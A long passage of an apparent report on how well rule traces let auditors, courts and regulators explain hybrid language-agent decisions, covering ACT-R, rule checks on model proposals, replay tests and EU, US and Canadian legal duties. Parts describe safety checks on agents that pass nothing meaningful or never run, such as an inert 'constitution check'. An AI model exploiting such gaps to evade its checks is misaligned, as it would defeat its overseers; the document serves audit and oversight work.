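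The imitation was also weak. The researchers scored it by

−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the language model gave to the ACT-R program's actual choice in case i, and n is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. The trained model scored .65 on the test cases and the untrained one .904. Someone who gave each option a probability of .5 would score ln 2, which is .69. The trained model therefore did only slightly better than a coin toss, and the untrained one did worse. Most of the improvement came from training on the decisions, and adding the numbers from the traces made only a slight difference.

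An early version of a longer paper on this work, *Cognitive LLMs*, reports a related test with a larger Llama model. A statistical model fitted to the numbers inside the network predicted the ACT-R program's choice 64% of the time. When it had to predict both the choice and the strategy behind it, with six possible combinations, it was right 42% of the time. That is well above the 17% expected from guessing, but an explanation would need to get the strategy right. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that ACT-R makes the language model's decisions more explainable. Even a perfect imitation of the choices would not show that the network reached them in the same way as ACT-R.

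A reviewer for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* asked whether the trained language model had any advantage over the ACT-R program it had learned from. Wu and colleagues replied that the right comparison was with an untrained language model, because ACT-R's role was to train the language model, which adds the ability to handle ordinary language. They acknowledged that some preliminary results showed limited improvement. Comparing against an untrained model makes sense for studying whether the training works, but the reviewer's question matters more for an audit. If 18 rules can make the decision, the factory could have a language model translate the question into numbers and then use the rules to choose. It would then have a trace of the actual decision, though it would still have to check the translation.

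### Rules that are networks

*Neural Production Systems* (Goyal et al., 2021) describes another design, in which the agent does select one rule at each step, but each rule is a small neural network. The memory holds a list of numbers for each object in a scene. The program scores how well each rule fits each object, selects the best match, and uses that rule's network to change the object's numbers. In one experiment with handwritten digits that could move up, move down, turn left, or turn right, the program learned to use a separate rule for each change.

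A trace of this system might record that rule 3 changed object 2. The trace would pass the faithfulness test, since the change would have been different without rule 3. But an auditor who looked up rule 3 would find only weights. To learn what the rule does, the auditor would have to try it on many objects and summarize the results, for example as "turns the digit left". This summary is a hypothesis that may fail for an object nobody has tried. Knowing that one small network made the change is still useful, because a small network is easier to test than a large one that does everything. But the auditor still wouldn't know why the rule matched or whether it was right.

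*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), by Sumers and colleagues, compares a language model to a production system. Post's production rules rewrite strings of symbols. A language model also extends a string X to XY, choosing the continuation Y with a probability that depends on X, so it can be described as a probabilistic production system with rules of the form X → XY.

The comparison is formally correct, and it helps designers think of a prompt as a way to control which continuations are likely, but it helps an auditor very little. A rule such as COLD covers many situations with one short condition, whereas this description needs a separate rule for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are only ten pieces long. Nobody could write or review such a list, and deleting one rule would affect others because the same weights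 produce them all. Identifying the rule that fired would only repeat the prompt and output already in the log. Sumers and colleagues themselves describe opacity as the main disadvantage of language models compared with traditional production systems.

### What language agents have taken over from ACT-R and Soar

Most language agents have no production rules, but many have parts that resemble those of ACT-R and Soar. A July 2026 review, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compares 42 recent systems with ten older designs. A single coder scored each resemblance from 0, for a similar idea, to 4, for a mechanism that controls the agent and improves with experience. The review describes these scores as provisional.

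Several systems reach the top score for memory. They learn from results what to store, retrieve or discard, much as ACT-R adjusts the activation of its facts. In ACT-R, activation follows from a formula and a history of use, so an auditor can calculate why one fact was retrieved instead of another. In the newer systems, a trained policy often makes that choice, and the auditor has no comparable formula to check it with.

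The resemblance to Soar is also partial. Some agents classify their failures and choose a suitable remedy, others can return to an earlier state, and others learn from failed attempts. None of the 42 reviewed systems combines these steps as Soar does. Soar records the type of impasse, solves it in a separate workspace and stores a rule with only the conditions that mattered to the solution. CogRec, which was not in the review, comes closer because it runs on Soar, but the conditions in its rules come from a language model's account of its reasons.

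The review also points out that language agents often store plans and lessons as ordinary text, whose effect depends on how a model later interprets it. Suppose a refund agent saves the note "be careful with large claims from new customers". An auditor can find the note in the log and read it as easily as a production rule, but it has no fixed condition for applying it and no fixed action. One version of the language model might refer a claim for 40 because of the note, while the next version might approve the same claim with the same note in its prompt.

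## What can a rule trace show when rules only check a model's proposals?

A written note such as "be careful with large claims" constrains a language model only as far as the model follows it. A designer who wants a firmer limit can have the model propose each action and have rules allow, block or replace it before it takes effect. This takes far fewer rules than a production system, because the rules don't have to cover everything the agent should do. It also changes what an auditor can explain from the log, because the rules no longer choose the action.

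### The Structured Cognitive Loop

Kim (2025), in *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents*, describes a design of this kind called the Structured Cognitive Loop. One of its test tasks is to look up the weather in San Francisco, Miami and Atlanta and plan a trip. If all three cities are above 55°F, the agent should choose the coolest and draw a picture of its weather. The design has five phases:

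1. Retrieval runs once, at the start. It gathers outside information and turns the request into structured instructions.
2. Cognition is the language model. It reads the instructions and the stored results, then proposes an action with a reason, such as looking up San Francisco because memory has no weather for it.
3. Control checks the proposal and either passes or rejects it.
4. Action carries out a proposal that has passed.
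5. Memory stores the result and the reason, along with any rejected proposal, and the loop returns to Cognition.

Kim compares Control to the part of an expert system that applies the rules. But the expert system MYCIN used its rules to reach a conclusion, whereas Control only checks a proposal the model made.

### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

The loop has two kinds of rule. The first is the "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, such as to cite evidence and avoid repeating a call. The model may or may not follow these instructions. The second is Control's checks, which are code. Kim prints two of them. One rejects a proposal that lists no evidence, and the other rejects a request for information already in memory. The code always returns the same verdict for the same proposal and memory.

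This difference can be very large. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rule in a simulated science laboratory, where an agent has to select the thermometer before the object it will measure. The wrong order can end the task at once. The agent got the order wrong in 70% of episodes without the rule, and also in 70% with the rule written in the prompt. When a program removed the forbidden action from the agent's options, the figure fell to 0%. In a simulated shop, the figures were 40% without the rules, 39% with them in the prompt and 1% with them in code.

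The count of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because the same program both prevented violations and counted them. Most of these tests also used one fairly small model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, and a stronger model might follow written rules more often. But finding a rule in the agent's prompt doesn't show an auditor that the agent obeyed it.

A rule in code guarantees only what the code tests. Kim's evidence check rejects a proposal if its list of references is empty. In the log printed in the paper, the final decision cites three items of weather data under names that don't appear in the earlier entries. The names probably refer to the data in those entries, but the check would pass them even if they referred to nothing.

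### The basis for "complete decision traceability"

Kim reports that the loop "maintains complete decision traceability". The main evidence is one run of the weather task, in which a simple program that follows the rules replaced the language model and the tools were simulated. Kim chose this setup so that others could repeat the run exactly. The run took four loops, and the software recorded all 13 trace entries and found no violations.

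Completeness here means that every expected entry was present. This is a reasonable but very small test of the logging software. It doesn't test whether the entries explain a real model's choices, because the run didn't use one. Control also approved all four proposals, so the run could not show that it stops bad ones. Kim compares the result with completeness scores of 30 to 70% for other agents. Those scores are derived from earlier papers that used different tasks, which Kim acknowledges as a limitation.

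A second experiment did include a rejection. The agent had to divide five tasks among four employees, and nobody could have more than 40% of the tasks. Its first plan gave Bob two tasks, which is exactly 40%, and Control rejected it because Bob had too much work. The second plan gave Dana two tasks, and Control passed it as balanced. Whether the limit allows 40% or not, one of these verdicts must be wrong. An auditor can discover this because the log includes the rejected plan and the reason, which many agents' logs would leave out.

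Kim also put a version with GPT-4o online. It handled more than 150 requests, and Control detected no violations. But that count excludes any violations Control failed to detect.

### A rule language and a decision table

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which passed peer review for a 2026 software engineering conference, presents a language for writing rules about agents, so a shop that wants such checks doesn't have to invent a format for them. Each rule has a name, a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, the rule "inspect_transfer" triggers when the agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the agent has to ask the user before going ahead.

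A useful log entry would contain the rule's name, the proposed transfer, the result of each condition and the user's answer. How much this explains depends on the response. AgentSpec has four:

- stop the agent
- ask the user
- carry out a fixed action instead
- return the problem to the language model, which proposes something else

The log shows why a rule rejected the model's proposal. It also shows the reason for what happened next if the rule stopped the agent or substituted a fixed action, but not if the model proposed a replacement.

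In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 59% to 54%. Completion can fall much further when the rules suit the task badly. Zhao and colleagues also tried AgentSpec, with rules written by a language model, and their agent completed none of 100 shopping tasks, so a log without violations may come from an agent that gets nothing done.

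Businesses also use decision tables, in which each row is a rule that matches certain inputs to an outcome. Decision Model and Notation is a widely used standard for these tables, and *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025) illustrates it with a loan approval. QCon AI's *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, the summary of a talk by Alex Porcelli, describes an agent that helps a bank's analysts assess customers. The agent collects facts from documents, bank records and internal notes, then passes them to a decision model, which classifies the customer's risk. Porcelli's company builds such systems, so the summary is better evidence of how they work than of how well they perform.

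A software vendor's blog post, TIATON's *Observability for Decisions*, gives an example log of a loan decision. The log records a credit score of 620, an income of 45,000, the number of the matching row in each table, and the outcome, a manual review. An auditor can look up the rows and confirm that these inputs lead to that outcome.

A log shows more about why a decision was made when a table determines the outcome than when rules only check a model's proposal. But if the agent misread an income of 54,000 as 45,000, the table would give the correct outcome for the wrong income.

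### Permission and choice

Suppose the shop's language model proposes what to do with each refund claim, and a rule named LIMIT CHECK blocks any payment above the refund limit. A customer claims 40, the limit is 50, and the model proposes paying. The log records that LIMIT CHECK passed and that the shop paid 40. This shows why the agent was allowed to pay, but not why the model proposed a payment instead of a referral, a replacement coat or a request for a photograph, all of which the rules would also have allowed.

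A calculation can show how much of a choice the rules leave open. Suppose the agent has 200 possible actions, all equally likely before anyone knows the rules or the model's choice, and the rules forbid 50 of them. One bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. Picking one action out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, which divides as follows:

log₂ 200 = log₂ (200/150) + log₂ 150

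7.644 = 0.415 + 7.229

The rules settle about 0.42 bits, or 5% of the choice, and the model settles the rest. Stricter rules would settle more:

| Actions the rules leave | Bits settled by the rules | Bits settled by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.42 | 7.23 |
| 20 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 6.64 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.64 | 0 |

To settle half of the choice, the rules would have to narrow it to about 14 actions. A production system whose rules never match at the same time is in the bottom row because its rules settle the whole choice. When two of ACT-R's rules match, utilities and noise settle the rest of the choice.

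The figures are based on all actions being equally likely. If a model would have proposed one of the forbidden actions only 2% of the time, the rules settle just 0.03 bits of the choice. Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that rules often have few proposals to reject. When they replayed 715 recorded actions from the science laboratory, their rules fired 63 times, so at least 91% of the actions triggered no rule.

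The calculation in bits measures only how much of the agent's choice an auditor can explain from the rules, not how much each rule matters. A rule that forbids one disastrous action out of 200 accounts for less than 0.01 bits of the choice, yet it may be the most valuable rule the agent has.

A passed check also doesn't count as a cause under the report's test. If someone had deleted LIMIT CHECK before the claim for 40 arrived, the shop would still have paid. In Kim's weather task, removing Control would likewise have left all four actions unchanged. A log of passed checks can therefore be accurate without naming anything that produced the action. A rule that blocks a proposal does count as a cause, because the agent would have carried out the proposal without it.

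### When compliance is the question

Defenders of this design can reply that many auditors don't need to know why the model made a proposal, only whether the shop ever paid more than its limit or whether a member of staff approved every large payment. An auditor can answer both questions from a log that records the amount, the limit in force and the approval, and can repeat the checks on the stored data without running the model. The defenders are right about audits of this kind, where trying to explain the model's choice would be wasted effort.

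But as Nian and colleagues proved, the log is enough only if it contains the facts the policy depends on. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study actions that look proper and have the user's authorisation but break a company's policy because of a fact the agent can't see. For example, an employee might ask an agent to send a document to a colleague who has moved to a team that isn't allowed to read it. If neither the agent nor the check has data on the colleague's current team, the log will show that the action passed, even though it broke the policy.

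Other policies depend on what was said in a conversation. For example, a company may require the customer's explicit agreement before an agent acts, and no single value in the agent's request to a tool can show that the customer agreed. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adds a second language model that reads the conversation and checks the proposal against the policy. In simulated airline customer service, this raised the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. It also caught more violations than checks on single values did, while blocking fewer actions. But the second model's verdicts are themselves learned behavior, so an auditor has to examine both models.

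Compliance also shows little about fairness between customers. If the model pays one customer's claim for 40 and refers another customer's identical claim, both actions comply with LIMIT CHECK. A customer who complains about the difference is questioning a choice that the rules left to the model.

### Does the rule layer do anything?

So far, the argument has assumed that the checks run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, published an audit in October 2026 that gives reason to verify this. They examined an open-source agent whose documentation lists 25 modules named after ideas in cognitive science, such as causal reasoning, self-awareness and a global workspace. For each module they asked four questions:

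1. What does it compute?
2. Is it a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple rule of thumb under a grander name, an empty placeholder, or something that doesn't match its name?
3. Does the value it computes reach any output?
4. What side effects does it have?

To count as reaching an output, a value had to affect what the program did next or the content it returned. Language-model agents traced the code and gave line numbers as evidence. In 18 of the 25 modules, the value never reached any output. Of the other seven, four added only decoration, such as a label in front of the text. Two did real work, but the program discarded the result or replaced it with a fake success. One called a language model but never used seven results it had computed. None of these seven modules affected which step the program took next.

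One module was supposed to filter incoming signals and send emergencies to a "constitution check", but it never did so in the tests. Although it was connected to four other modules, it called none of them, so a diagram of the system would have shown a safeguard that did not operate.

The researchers also ran experiments on 11 of the modules, after writing down their predictions. For example, they gave the global workspace 200 different contents, and it returned the same score every time. Of the 61 predictions, including those for one experiment on a second system, 53 were correct, five were wrong, two were partly settled, and one was too ambiguously worded to judge.

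The researchers then repaired two modules to find out whether the method could tell a disconnected mechanism from one that had never existed. A planner that had solved 1 of 36 test tasks solved 23 after four repairs and all 36 after a fifth. A controller's error fell by 52% once the program used the values it had been discarding, although the researchers had chosen a task that suited the controller. The causal reasoning module had nothing to reconnect because it contained no method for working out which of two things caused the other, and it did no better than chance at this.

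The second system had a fault that matters more for rule layers. The system measured how strongly its parts influenced one another and included a check to stop random noise from passing as a real result. The check worked when the researchers ran it separately, but in the live program it silently failed to run because a list that should have covered four components covered only two. As a result, noise passed as a real result. Reading the check's code or testing it alone would not have revealed the fault.

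The audit covers essentially one repository, plus a single module in another. The researchers did not choose the repository as a representative sample. Fourteen of the 25 modules had no experiment, and nobody measured how reliably the language-model agents judged the code. Few of the modules were rule checks on proposed actions. The audit shows that an agent can have many named mechanisms with no effect, but not how common this is.

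A census in November 2026 covered more systems in less depth. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Testability Gap*, checked the documentation of 59 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that describe themselves as cognitive architectures:

| Code files named in the documentation | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 22% |
| All of them exist | 21 | 36% |
| At least one does not exist | 25 | 42% |

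In the typical project with missing files, 8% of the named files were missing, which may just be carelessness. But outdated documentation explains few of the cases, because 159 of the 186 missing files had never existed in any earlier version that the researchers could see. Only one of the 59 projects came with tests that could prove its claims false. Five older projects, including ACT-R and Soar, had no missing files, though five are too few for a firm comparison.

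The census shows that an auditor should not rely on documentation as evidence that a rule layer exists. The researchers ran none of the programs, so we can't tell from the census whether the files that exist do what their names suggest.

### Testing a rule by changing it

To find out whether a rule has any effect, an auditor can change it and run the decision again. With the claim for 40, the test could go as follows:

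1. Restore the agent's state just before the decision and rerun it unchanged. The model should propose paying again, or do so about as often as its randomness allows.
2. Keep that proposal, lower the recorded limit from 50 to 30, and run only the checks. LIMIT CHECK should now block the payment. If the money still goes out, the check is disconnected or reads its limit from somewhere else.
3. Restore the limit and delete LIMIT CHECK. The payment should go ahead as before, which confirms that the check permitted the payment but did not cause it.
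4. Lower the limit again and let the model make a new proposal, many times. If it now tends to propose a referral, the limit influences the model as well as the check.

The second and third steps need no language model. Because their rules were also in code, Zhao and colleagues could run a new rule over old logs and see which actions it would have blocked. They also reworded the agents' goals in four ways that kept the meaning, and none of the rules' decisions changed. When they changed the meaning, the rules blocked 22 more actions. A rule that works should pass both tests, because it should respond to the facts it covers and ignore wording.

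The fourth step has to allow for the model's randomness. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs of the same version from the disagreement between the two versions. Suppose the model refers the claim in 40% of runs with a limit of 50 and in 90% with a limit of 30. A run from one version will differ from a run from the other 58% of the time. But two runs with the higher limit will differ 48% of the time, and two with the lower limit 18%, an average of 33%. The remaining 25 percentage points are evidence that the limit had an effect. If the model referred the claim in 80% of runs whatever the limit, runs from different versions would still differ 32% of the time, but so would runs from the same version, and the subtraction would correctly leave zero.

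Xu and colleagues used the method to test how agents use stored results. Swapping the scores of past actions changed the models' later choices, but moving each action together with its score elsewhere in the record did not. The models therefore responded to which score belonged to which action, not to the order of the record.

Restoring the earlier state is difficult because the saved state can omit something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of the same state always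 agreed, so an auditor who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the restoration was exact. The saved states lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) requires a log to contain what any replay needs, such as the model's version and full input, as well as what any monitoring program could see and the permissions and policies in force. The policies matter most for a rule layer. If the log records that LIMIT CHECK passed but not that the limit was 50, the auditor can't know what to change, and a test with today's limit may give a different answer from the one the shop's software gave originally.

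## Can auditors, courts and regulators use rule traces?

A log can contain everything needed to replay a decision and still be of little use to someone who misinterprets it. Researchers have tested how well people understand readable models, but mostly with members of the public rather than auditors. The law also often entitles customers and regulators to something other than a trace.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

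*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), one of the most careful tests, reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group worked without a model. The other four had a model that used either two facts about each flat (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and they saw either the model's formula or only its predictions. The predictions for the test flats were the same in all four groups, so any difference in behaviour between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

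After ten practice flats, participants with a model did the following for each of twelve new flats:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, although the model was more accurate than the participants. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions.

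Suppose, for example, that the model prices a flat by adding $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It would price a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms and 700 square feet at $1.6 million, and the same flat with one bathroom at $1 million. A reader can check both sums and still overlook that few buyers would pay $600,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat. The formula doesn't include bedrooms, so following it gives the reader no reason to think about them.

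The later experiments support this explanation. The second scaled the prices down to typical American levels and gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with a formula corrected the mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual flats, and for them the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared. The researchers suggest that the formula's details overloaded people, so they failed to notice what was odd about the flat.

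Following a model and noticing its errors are therefore different skills. A person can follow a model using only what it contains, but must compare its result with something outside the model to notice an error. Likewise, an auditor can't detect the refund agent's false entry "no earlier claim" by following the trace.

An auditor could use both remedies by deciding what should have happened to a claim before opening the trace and by having software flag unusual claims. The evidence for the first remedy is weaker because it comes from comparing separate experiments. Auditors have more training and time than the online participants, who were paid $2.50 for a session, so the effect may be smaller for them.

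### Which rules are hard to read

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested lists of rules, which are closer to a production system than a price formula is. It found that almost every kind of added complexity slowed readers down, and that extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated use of the same variable. If the refund agent had one rule that defined a "trusted customer" and another that paid trusted customers, a reader would have to remember the definition while applying the second rule.

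The order of rules matters too. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students used rules from five methods to predict the outcome of two cases. They were least accurate with the method that joins its rules by "else if", so that each rule applies only if no earlier one does. The most compact rules took them less than half as long to use as the rules from two of the other methods. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an earlier comparison in which people also interpreted separate if-then rules more accurately and quickly than an if-then-else list. ACT-R's rules look like separate if-then rules, but an auditor still has to consider the other rules that matched.

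People do not necessarily find shorter rules more plausible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) asked online workers which of two rules seemed more plausible. They clearly preferred the longer rule on two of the datasets and showed no general preference for shorter ones. A reviewer may therefore approve a rule written by a language model because its extra conditions make it sound well considered.

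Recent work on agents has produced more readable programs than tests with people. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) trains programs that choose between methods of scheduling work. One condition selects the method that gives priority to the job with the most work left if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where AO reflects how many operations are available and ST how much their durations vary. The other three letters stand for further measurements of the schedule. If those three are 0 and AO is .5, the total is 1.23 when ST is .2, and the program selects the method. When ST is .9, the total is −.06 and it doesn't. A user can trace this choice exactly, but the condition is in effect a perceptron with five inputs. It is much harder to take in than "if the furnace is off". The paper leaves studies with human participants to future work.

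*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes a way to measure readability without participants, because user studies are expensive. Its results broadly agree with those of user studies, and it finds that no type of program best balances readability and performance on every task. *ReShap* (2026) uses two tasks with human participants. In one, they look at a scene from an Atari game and use a readable policy to predict what the agent will do. In the other, they watch pairs of clips and rate their trust in each agent on a five-point scale. Neither task measures whether people notice a bad decision. Given the experiments with flats, neither a correct prediction nor a high trust rating is good evidence that they would.

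### The customer's right to an explanation

A customer who wants to contest a decision usually needs less detail than an auditor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered how much detail the law requires. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain personal data equal weight. The score it sent CK indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

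The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated the same way over about a year.

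The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

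A company could therefore not meet this duty by sending a customer the refund agent's 19-line trace. But with the buffer contents added, the shop could easily write a suitable explanation from it. A customer who claimed 60 could learn that the limit was 50 and that the shop would have approved a claim of up to that amount. (Whether a refund is important enough for the GDPR's right to apply is a separate matter.)

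The shop can also produce such an explanation without rules, by changing the customer's data and running a neural network again. But if a rule has a single threshold, the shop can read the answer directly from the rule.

Explanations of this kind can also mislead when the rules don't fully determine the decision. Suppose noise makes ACT-R refer a claim for 40 from a customer with an earlier claim. The shop could truthfully write that it would have approved the claim without the earlier one. The customer would reasonably conclude that the earlier claim was decisive, although the agent approves 88% of identical claims from customers with the same history.

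In a hybrid agent, the explanation also has to cover what happens before the rules apply. If a rule refuses a refund because the damage score is .71 and the threshold is .75, telling the customer about the threshold leaves out how their address affected the score. The Court of Justice referred to variations in the personal data, so the shop would also have to test how changing that data affects the network's score.

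The judgment treats the accuracy of the data separately, and people can check their personal data under another part of the same GDPR article. Companies can't withhold all information by claiming trade secrets. They have to give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An auditor working for that authority could therefore receive the full trace even when the customer receives only a short explanation.

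### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for keeping logs and for explaining decisions. Both duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for assessing credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar agent that handles loans could.

The Act's text on logging, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people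 who verified the result. The article does not require any system to log the rules that fired, the options it rejected or the reasons for its choice.

Two further articles require organisations to keep the logs for at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out this duty for providers, the companies that develop the system or put it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets it out for deployers, the organisations that use the system, which must also monitor it and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. The six-month minimum covers only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws can set different periods. Six months may be too short for an audit. If a customer complains after eight months, a lender that kept its records for only six months may have neither the trace nor the log that shows which version of the rules was in force.

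The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amendment, the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This may lead to disputes about agents that write new rules for themselves, because it isn't obvious how many new rules count as a significant change.

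Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but only of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may matter most when an AI system makes a recommendation and an employee makes the final decision. A rule trace would then cover only part of the decision, since it doesn't show how the employee used the recommendation.

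The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before then.

The Act mostly treats rules and learned components alike, with some exceptions. If a system is developed without training on data, the Act's data-quality requirements cover only the data used to test it. A hybrid agent wouldn't benefit, because it has a trained component. The amendment also lists the types of AI that an official assessment body can be qualified to examine, with separate codes for expert systems, generative AI and agentic AI. A hybrid agent may therefore need assessors with more than one kind of expertise.

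### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

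If a rule refuses every applicant with an income below 30,000, its trace shows the reason for the refusal. But if a network calculates a score and the rule refuses every applicant who scores below 600, the trace shows only that the score was too low, which the regulation does not accept as a reason. The lender still has to work out which factors lowered the score, just as it would without the rule.

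Even an accurate reason may not justify a refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should focus more on whether a decision is justified than on how an algorithm reached it. Clancey found the same gap between explanation and justification in MYCIN. If a lender's rule refuses people who have moved house recently, "length of residence" may accurately explain a refusal, but an applicant who moved for a better job has good grounds to object to the rule.

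### Records of who approved a model

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), comes closer to addressing justification. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions. The guideline's definition of a model includes methods based on expert judgement as well as machine learning, so a set of handwritten rules for granting loans could count as a model.

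OSFI expects an institution to keep a record of every model that carries more than negligible risk. The record should include the model's version, the date it went into use, its data sources, approved uses and known limitations, and the people or groups who reviewed and approved it. The reviewers must be independent of the developers and should examine whether the model's basic approach is sound. How explainable a model has to be depends on its purpose, its autonomy and its possible effects on customers.

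These records cover much of what rule provenance requires, but for a whole model instead of each rule. If a bank approves version 4 of an agent with 500 rules, the record identifies who approved the version but may not show whether anyone examined rule 317. The guideline also lists parameter changes among the events that should lead to a new review. ACT-R changes its utilities after every reward, so a bank using it would need to either decide in advance how much change requires a review or turn learning off between reviews.

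The duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Audit questions covered | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation | What produced the decision, and partly why not the alternative | Neither a rule trace nor an event log alone. A short explanation based on a trace can, if the rules made the decision |
| GDPR access to personal data | Were the recorded facts true? | Neither alone. The person needs a copy of the data |
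| AI Act logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | What happened? | An event log with the relevant events |
| AI Act explanation (Article 86) | What produced the decision, in outline | Neither alone. The explanation must include the AI system's role |
| US credit-refusal notice | What produced the refusal | A rule trace can supply the reasons if the rules use the applicant's data directly. An event log usually can't |
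| Canadian guideline | Was the model sound, and who approved it? | Neither. It requires records of review and approval |

None of these duties specifically requires a rule trace. A company that only wants to comply with the logging articles can keep a plain event log, even if its agent's rule layer could provide much more.

### Disclosing the program

A company could also publish its program for people to check. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a program treats people fairly. It can be insufficient because even experts may be unable to predict what a complicated program will do. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the company used it for a particular decision. If the program makes a random choice, such as ACT-R's choice between two matching rules, the company could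 rerun it until it got the result it wanted.

Disclosure can be unnecessary because cryptography offers another way to check that a company applied the same program to everyone:

1. Before it makes any decisions, the company publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the program. The string doesn't reveal the program, but the company can't later pretend that it came from a different one.
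2. For each decision, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the committed program gives that result for that person's data, again without revealing the program.
3. The person, or a court, checks the proof.

The company can commit to its random numbers in the same way, which prevents it from redrawing them until it gets the outcome it wants. Such a proof would have helped CK, who had reason to doubt that the credit agency's account matched its calculation. But it would only have shown that the agency followed its program, not that the program assessed people sensibly.

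Defenders of explicit rules can reply that disclosure is more useful when people can understand what they receive. If the shop publishes APPROVE SMALL REFUND and the limit of 50, a customer can argue that 50 is too low or notice that the shop applied a limit of 30. The customer could do neither with the weights of a network. This reply is convincing when a few rules make the whole decision, but weaker when there are thousands, as in XCON. In either case, people would still need proof that the published rules were the ones in use.

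How useful it is to disclose a hybrid agent's rules depends on what those rules leave to the network. A customer who reads "approve the refund if the damage score is above .75" still doesn't know what makes a coat score .75. The shop could remove personal details from past claims and publish the photographs with their scores, so the customer can compare the coats.
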